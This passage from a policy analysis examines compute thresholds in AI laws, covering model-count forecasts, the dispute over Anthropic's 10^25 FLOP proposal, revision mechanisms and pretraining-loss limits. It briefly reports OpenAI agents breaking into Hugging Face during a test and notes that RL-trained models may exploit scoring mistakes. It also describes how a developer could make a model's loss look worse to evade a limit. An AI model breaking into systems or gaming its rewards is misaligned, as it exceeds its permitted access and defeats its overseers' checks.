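But the regulator would have far less evidence than a bank supervisor. Even 250 trading days are a weak test of a bank's risk model. An accurate model fails five or more times in about 11 percent of years, and one that fails twice as often as it should still has about a 44 percent chance of failing four times or fewer. A regulator might see ten important new AI models in a year. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of revealing a miss, the first failure would take five years on average to appear. If training methods improved threefold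 each year, the compute needed for the ability would by then have fallen by a factor of 243. A regulator who waited for failures before widening the margin would be much too slow, so most of the margin has to be there from the start.

### How many models each threshold catches

The burden of a wide margin grows as more companies train large models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning used Epoch AI's data on notable models to project the distribution of training compute among future models, then counted those above each threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a similar method. It projects the number of notable models released each year and the size of the largest training run, which grows 4.6-fold a year in its main scenario. It then assigns compute to the models by sampling at random from the historical distribution of compute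 below the largest run.

| Threshold | Kumar and Manning, end of 2026 | Epoch AI, start of 2027 | Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | Epoch AI, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 77 | | 165 (103 to 306) | |
| 10^26 | 24 | About 30 (10 to 80) | 81 (45 to 148) | 235 (61 to 528) |
| 10^27 | 2 | | | |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90 percent intervals, while Epoch AI's ranges come from two other scenarios. In the lower one, spending on the largest computing cluster levels off and only one or two developers keep up. In the higher one, that cluster costs about $1 trillion by 2030 and many companies train models near the frontier.

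The two forecasts for the turn of 2027 are close, but both use the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Both may also undercount the models a law would cover. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 was built on V3, but a regulator might want separate paperwork for each. The projections also leave out models not classed as notable. This matters little near the frontier but a great deal far below it, where Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP and classed only 156 as notable.

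The forecasts are hard to check against what happened in 2026 because Epoch AI's list of models at or above 10^25 FLOP stops around mid-2025. The list has 33 entries, and another 22 models might belong on it. Reaching 77 by the end of 2026 would take 44 more in about 18 months, or fewer if some of the uncertain ones qualify. That seems plausible, and it fits Bertuzzi's report in April 2026 that tens of models would soon be over the European threshold.

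The forecasts for 10^26 look more doubtful. Only two models on the list have estimates above that figure, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI calls the second estimate speculative, and several other models, including o3, have no estimate. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that a forecaster could easily have counted too many models above the threshold.

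Estimates for GPT-4.5 show how uncertain the counts are. Epoch AI's list puts the model at 6.4 × 10^25, below the American threshold, while Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27, roughly 60 times higher. Until developers publish their totals, nobody outside the companies can say how many models the American threshold covers.

By Kumar and Manning's figures for the end of 2026, lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 covers 53 more models. If examining each one costs $1 million, the total is $53 million. In the worked example, the lower threshold reduces the first-day chance of missing the dangerous ability by 48 percentage points. If an examination always prevented the harm, the lower threshold would be worth the money when a miss costs more than about $110 million. The state laws are aimed at disasters that cause mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage.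 At that scale, the lower threshold would be worth the money even if examinations prevented only one disaster in eight.

The next step down is harder to justify. Lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^24.5 reduces the chance by only 2 percentage points on the first day, but by 32 points after two years. A legislature that expects to leave the threshold alone for years therefore has a much better reason to accept the extra burden than one that can change it quickly.

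Money spent on examinations is only part of the cost. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* describes rules that reach too far as a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. It also warns that a wide definition makes an exceptional set of rules less targeted. If a regulator with a fixed staff has to examine 77 models instead of 24, it has less than a third as much time for each. But a developer with several covered models may need only one safety framework and one security programme, so the cost to companies should grow more slowly than the number of models.

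### The dispute over 10^25

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed combining a low compute threshold with a test of company size, to get the benefit of the low threshold without most of the extra burden. A developer would be covered only if it trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

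Covered developers would face heavier duties than in California. They would have to hire an independent evaluator and let it read an unredacted risk report and test their most capable models. They would also have to certify each year that they had followed their safety framework. A government agency would review the criteria for coverage at least once a year. The proposal acknowledges that dangerous models may eventually need less compute, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense.

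In October a draft bill based on the proposal leaked to the press. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said it translated the framework into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to the number. He wrote on X that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 that leading models use. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he argued rich laboratories could absorb the costs more easily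 than smaller rivals.

Anthropic responds that the size test exempts start-ups. "It's hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold," Cesar Fernandez, who handles its relations with state and local governments, told WIRED, referring to the revenue figure. WIRED countered that a handful of promising ones arguably could. Lawfare notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the $500 million conditions in the California and New York laws protect smaller companies, and that start-ups dispute this. An earlier Anthropic proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, suggested a cut-off of around $100 million, so the revenue figure has at least moved in start-ups' favour.

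Anthropic has the stronger argument about today's start-ups. At Clark's estimate of $10 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP, many young companies could afford to cross the compute threshold, but very few of them earn $500 million from AI or spend $1 billion on research. Small companies are therefore exempt almost entirely because of the size test, and raising the threshold to 10^26 would make little difference to them.

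Sacks is more convincing about the future, since he wrote that the bill would "eventually" reach most of Silicon Valley. The revenue figure is adjusted for inflation, but the industry's sales are growing much faster than prices, so the bill will probably cover more companies over time unless the agency raises the figure in its yearly reviews. The framework's scope provisions also don't make clear how to treat a large software company that fine-tunes somebody else's model. If the original developer's compute counted, the bill could reach companies that have never trained a large model from scratch. Even then, "most of Silicon Valley" is a considerable exaggeration.

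His point about costs applies mainly to companies that have just grown large enough to be covered. If the duties cost $20 million a year, they would take 4 percent of revenue from a company earning $500 million and 0.04 percent from one earning $50 billion. Anthropic would be among the companies that could pay most easily, so it is fair to examine its motives. Amodei said in an August exchange that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow frontier companies down, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

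The hundredfold gap is a weaker objection than it sounds because Sacks measures from the leading models, while Anthropic describes its criteria as based on what it currently takes to train a potentially dangerous model. Suppose leading models use 10^27 FLOP, as Sacks says, and a dangerous ability is expected to appear only at that scale. With the error and rate of improvement from the worked example, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have a 2 percent chance of missing the ability after two years and a 13 percent chance after three. A cautious regulator would therefore want about a hundredfold margin for a rule that had to last two years. If the ability can appear in models like the Claude models that took less than 10^26 FLOP, the margin is less than tenfold.

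The size test has a drawback that neither side has stressed. A company with $100 million in revenue and a research budget of $300 million could train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold, and have no duties under Anthropic's proposal. Lowering the compute threshold further would not change this, because the company would still be too small. In the worked example, that model would have a 27 percent chance of having the dangerous ability on the first day and a 64 percent chance after a year of better methods.

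## Review dates, second triggers and other measures

As training methods improve, even a compute threshold set with a wide margin eventually becomes outdated, so the rule also needs a way to adjust. Legislators can let officials revise the number, add a second trigger for models below it, tie the threshold to the largest training run, or measure something other than compute.

### Revising the number

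The European Commission can change its 10^25 threshold without a new law. Article 51 of the AI Act requires it to amend the figure by delegated act, a regulation that the Commission adopts itself, when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by three months. This delay matters little, because if training methods improve threefold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by only a factor of 1.7 in six months.

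Deciding to start it has taken longer. Bertuzzi reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, and he described a tension between keeping up with the market and giving companies predictable rules. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, as *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* notes, but no single number can both exclude the harmless models now above it and include the dangerous ones now below it. If the Commission had raised its threshold to 10^26, most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models would be below it.

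In California, only the Legislature can change the 10^26 figure. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covers, but legislators replaced that power with a yearly report, according to a California Assembly bill analysis. One version of the vetoed SB 1047 would also have required a state agency to update the definition every year by regulation, subject to a board's approval, according to LegiPlex, which tracks legislation.

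The California Department of Technology must deliver its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. California laws normally take effect in the January after they pass, so even a prompt change would probably not apply until 2028. If a development came just after the first report, the department's recommendations would not address it until the second, and the law might not reflect it until January 2029.

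The department must weigh five things:

- comparable thresholds in international standards and federal law
- the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government
- whether developers can tell, before they train or deploy a model, that the law will cover them
- how simple the test is to apply
- whether outsiders can verify the answer

Two of the five criteria, early determination and simplicity, favour compute over capability tests. Compute is harder to verify from outside, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had warned. None of the criteria covers how many dangerous models a definition misses, although the department must also ensure that its definitions reflect technological developments and the scientific literature.

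The department's evidence may also be out of date, because it accepted public comments only until the end of May 2026, before the July break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's December disclosure about its training compute. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. That is a sensible aim when nobody knows the right rule, but the law generates evidence mainly about the models it covers, so the department will learn least about the models the threshold misses.

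### What the Hugging Face break-in showed California

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. SB 53 did not cover the incident, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the legislator behind both SB 1047 and SB 53, called the omission a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the break-in, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

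Sam McCandlish of Anthropic blamed the 10^26 threshold for leaving the incident outside regulation. The threshold may not be the whole explanation, because SB 53 also defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a frontier model, for example, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that hurt nobody could therefore fall outside the reporting duty even if the threshold were lowered.

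In September, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. Their proposals, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), go well beyond a new compute threshold. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and widen incident reporting. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its successors.

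Standards that apply to every company would remove the risk of a dangerous model falling below the threshold, but they would burden many harmless developers. Wider incident reporting would directly correct the narrow definition, but only after something had gone wrong. The Legislature would still have to turn the proposals into law.

### Designation and capability tests

The European Commission can extend the systemic-risk duties to a model below 10^25 FLOP by designating it. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria:

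- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output
- benchmark results and other evidence of capability
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access
- the number of registered end-users

Designation could cover a model that has striking test results despite a modest FLOP count, whether because of reinforcement learning, distillation or an unexpected break in the scaling curve. But developers of models below the threshold don't have to notify the Commission, so it may hear about a model only after release. User numbers become available even later. If the developer has published the model's parameters, the Commission cannot use designation to recall copies that people have already downloaded.

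A law could also use a capability test as the trigger, so that duties begin when a model shows a particular dangerous ability. Nobody has to predict the ability from compute, so the rule still works if the scaling curve breaks. But the test comes too late for rules about training data or security during early training.

A model's failure on a test can also be less reassuring than it looks. If a model fails a task 100 times in a row, evaluators can be 95 percent confident only that its success rate is below about 3 percent. At a 3 percent success rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Ruling out success rates above 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 consecutive failures, which is expensive when each attempt lasts hours.

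Adding a second trigger doesn't always make a rule catch more. In South Korea a system must meet every criterion, so each new criterion narrows the rule. In the earlier worked example, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP had a 46 percent chance of missing a dangerous ability after two years. Suppose a capability test would miss it 20 percent of the time, for unrelated reasons. If either trigger is enough, the chance of a miss falls to 9 percent:

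0.46 × 0.20 ≈ 0.09

If the law requires both, the chance rises to 57 percent:

1 − (0.54 × 0.80) ≈ 0.57

The 9 percent figure assumes that somebody tests the models below the compute threshold. A law that requires testing only for models above it would provide little of this benefit.

### Rules that follow the company

If duties attach to a company and cover all its models, they apply whether a new ability came from pretraining, RL or a better method. The revenue tests in California, New York and Illinois don't work this way, because they apply only to developers of models above 10^26 operations.

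Revenue also lags behind capability. California uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue passed $500 million in February 2027 would not count as a large frontier developer until January 2028.

Attorney General Rob Bonta and state senator Josh Becker have introduced a California bill aimed at the five fastest-moving laboratories. Their Keeping Human Control of AI Act would cap the fraction of compute that these laboratories could spend on AI that improves itself, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter. Methods that improve threefold a year improve by about a third in a quarter, so these limits could keep up with them much better than a yearly report to legislators could.

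Regulating five companies also keeps the workload steady, but a sixth company would be exempt even if its models were nearly as capable. Company-based rules work best when a few rich developers are far ahead, and they offer little protection once smaller groups can distil or download similar models.

### A threshold that rises with the largest run

A rule could also keep the workload steady by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning project that this rule would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent range of 6 to 35. A fixed threshold catches a growing number of new models each year.

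The number stays steady because of how developers divide their compute. In 2023 about 90 percent of the training compute in Kumar and Manning's data went to models within one order of magnitude of the largest, and 8.6 percent went to models in the next order down. A simplified version of their method gives:

number of models ≈ 2.3 / (largest run's share of all training compute)

The 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. Dividing it by GPT-3's 46 percent share of training compute in 2020 gives five models, and dividing it by Minerva's 15 percent share in 2022 gives about 15. The absolute size of the runs cancels out, so a hundredfold increase in everyone's compute would leave the number of models unchanged. The forecast therefore depends on the assumption that developers will keep dividing their compute in the same way.

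A model that could help somebody make a pathogen doesn't become safe because a rival has trained a much larger one, so a threshold tied to the largest run can miss dangerous models. Suppose the largest run is 10^27 FLOP and the threshold is a tenth of that, 10^26, which is exactly where a dangerous ability begins. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, the threshold reaches 2.5 × 10^27 after two years. If methods also improve threefold a year, the ability by then needs only 1.1 × 10^25. Models trained with amounts of compute between those two figures, which differ by a factor of 225, would have the ability but escape the rule.

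A relative threshold would suit a law aimed only at the most advanced models, as the EU's definition is, if compute still identified those models. But with the largest runs at 10^27 FLOP, most of the 2026 Claude models would fall below the threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. Developers would also need to know the size of the largest run, which is usually secret. Outside estimates for GPT-4.5 differ by a factor of about 60, and a threshold based on them would vary as much. One company's huge, inefficient run could also raise the threshold enough to release its competitors from their duties.

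### Limits based on pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers measure progress by pretraining loss. They would agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until researchers could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of checking a model's written reasoning. These limits would be much stricter than existing compute thresholds, which generally let a developer continue as long as it meets its duties.

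KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), an article from a German AI news site, gives Pachocki's reasons. On OpenAI's internal code, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model. Soon after OpenAI switched to the recent model, solutions to long-open mathematical problems began appearing one after another in a single internal chat thread. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks AI research could see a similar burst as early as 2027.

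OpenAI would get from 0.76 to that range in about five to six months at the rate of 0.156 a year that METR researchers found for 2026. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, it would take roughly three to four years. A limit based on loss would apply whenever developers reached that range, so nobody would have to choose between these forecasts.

The main advantage of a loss limit over a compute limit is that it automatically accounts for better pretraining methods, which lower the loss even if the FLOP count stays the same. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee who, for this reason, thought loss was a much better basis than compute for pacing development.

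Loss gives no better information about where a danger begins. Pachocki says he doesn't know which abilities will appear as loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68, and that developers may not be testing for them today. He also acknowledges that nobody knows how low the loss can go. If the floor is 0.60, that step removes a fifth of the avoidable loss, but if the floor is 0.66, it removes half.

Replying for Anthropic, Jared Kaplan wrote that he was eager to collaborate on shared measures, and that a complete system would need to make up for the drawbacks of loss. His reply was more favourable than some coverage suggested. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) summarised it as saying that the brake would not work.

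The most serious drawback of using loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning (RL), which accounts for much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3. A limit on pretraining could even encourage developers to use more RL, as Lorica explains in describing Anthropic's position. That could increase risk, because RL has alignment problems of its own. For instance, a model trained on rewards may learn to exploit mistakes in the scoring instead of doing the task.

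Developers could also spend the pause finding better training methods, then use them all when it ended. If methods improved threefold during a year's pause, the first run afterwards would match a run three times as large using the old methods. Larsen and colleagues warn that somebody could leak or steal the unused methods, or that a company could break the agreement and catch up quickly. They still support a loss limit, as long as a reasonable third party enforces it, but would prefer one that also restricts research into better pretraining methods.

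### Gaming and comparing the loss

Companies usually try to make their benchmark scores look better, but a loss limit would give them a reason to make their models look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. If it gives Z a probability of zero, its loss on ordinary text is infinite.

A subtler version would be enough to evade a limit. If one token in 1,000 contains a Z, and the model gives each of those tokens a probability of e^(−100), they add about 0.1 to the average loss. A model with a true loss of 0.68 would then score 0.78 and look weaker than OpenAI's model at 0.76. Auditors could catch this by reading the training code and data, or by training the model briefly to see whether the missing ability returns. They would find it harder to judge a developer that had changed its training objective for legitimate reasons.

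Loss figures are hard to compare even when companies report them honestly. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose one company divides a 1,000-character passage into 250 tokens and another divides it into 300. If their models predict the whole passage equally well, with a total loss of 190, the first company reports a loss of 0.76 per token and the second reports 0.63. The second company appears to have passed the 0.68 limit, though its model is no better.

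Dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes this difference, giving 0.19 for both. OpenAI employees responded to the objection by saying that such adjustments were easy, and they are probably right about adjusting for tokens. The choice of text is a larger problem, because each company measures loss on its own private data. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set. It would need to cover more than code, since a model's loss on code may be a poor measure of its knowledge of biology.

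A lower loss doesn't guarantee more correct answers either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the less accurate of two models can have the lower loss if the more accurate one is less confident. For example, on ten questions with two possible answers each, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 every time gets all ten right with a loss of 0.51. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions and 0.4 on the tenth gets one wrong, but its loss is only 0.10. This is a reason not to rely on small differences in loss, though it doesn't undermine the broad trend across generations of models.

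Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates its compute. These measures could reveal faster progress before a new model is finished. They don't identify which model is dangerous, so a regulator would still need tests.

The table compares how well each design would correct the main failures, and how late the correction would come.

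| Design | Break in the curve | Drift from better methods | Inverse scaling | Saturation | How late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly review and a new law, as in California | Corrects it after evidence appears | Corrects it in steps | Only if reviewers examine safety tests | Weakens the evidence for a change | Usually one to two years |
| Delegated act, as in the EU | Corrects it after evidence appears | Corrects it in steps | Only if officials examine safety tests | Weakens the evidence for a change | Three to six months after adoption, plus the time to decide |
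| Designation of single models | Catches models that officials notice | Catches models that officials notice | Yes, if tests reveal it | Makes benchmark evidence less useful | Often after release |
| Capability test | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it also tests safe behaviour | Needs harder tests | After some or all of training |
| Company-based rule with testing | Yes, within covered companies | Yes, within covered companies | Yes, if tests reveal it | Needs harder tests | Before release for covered companies; never for exempt ones |
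| Threshold relative to the largest run | No | No, it widens the gap | No | Unaffected | Never |
| Pretraining-loss limit | Only a break between compute and loss | Only for pretraining methods | No | Unaffected until loss nears its floor | During pretraining; never for gains from RL |
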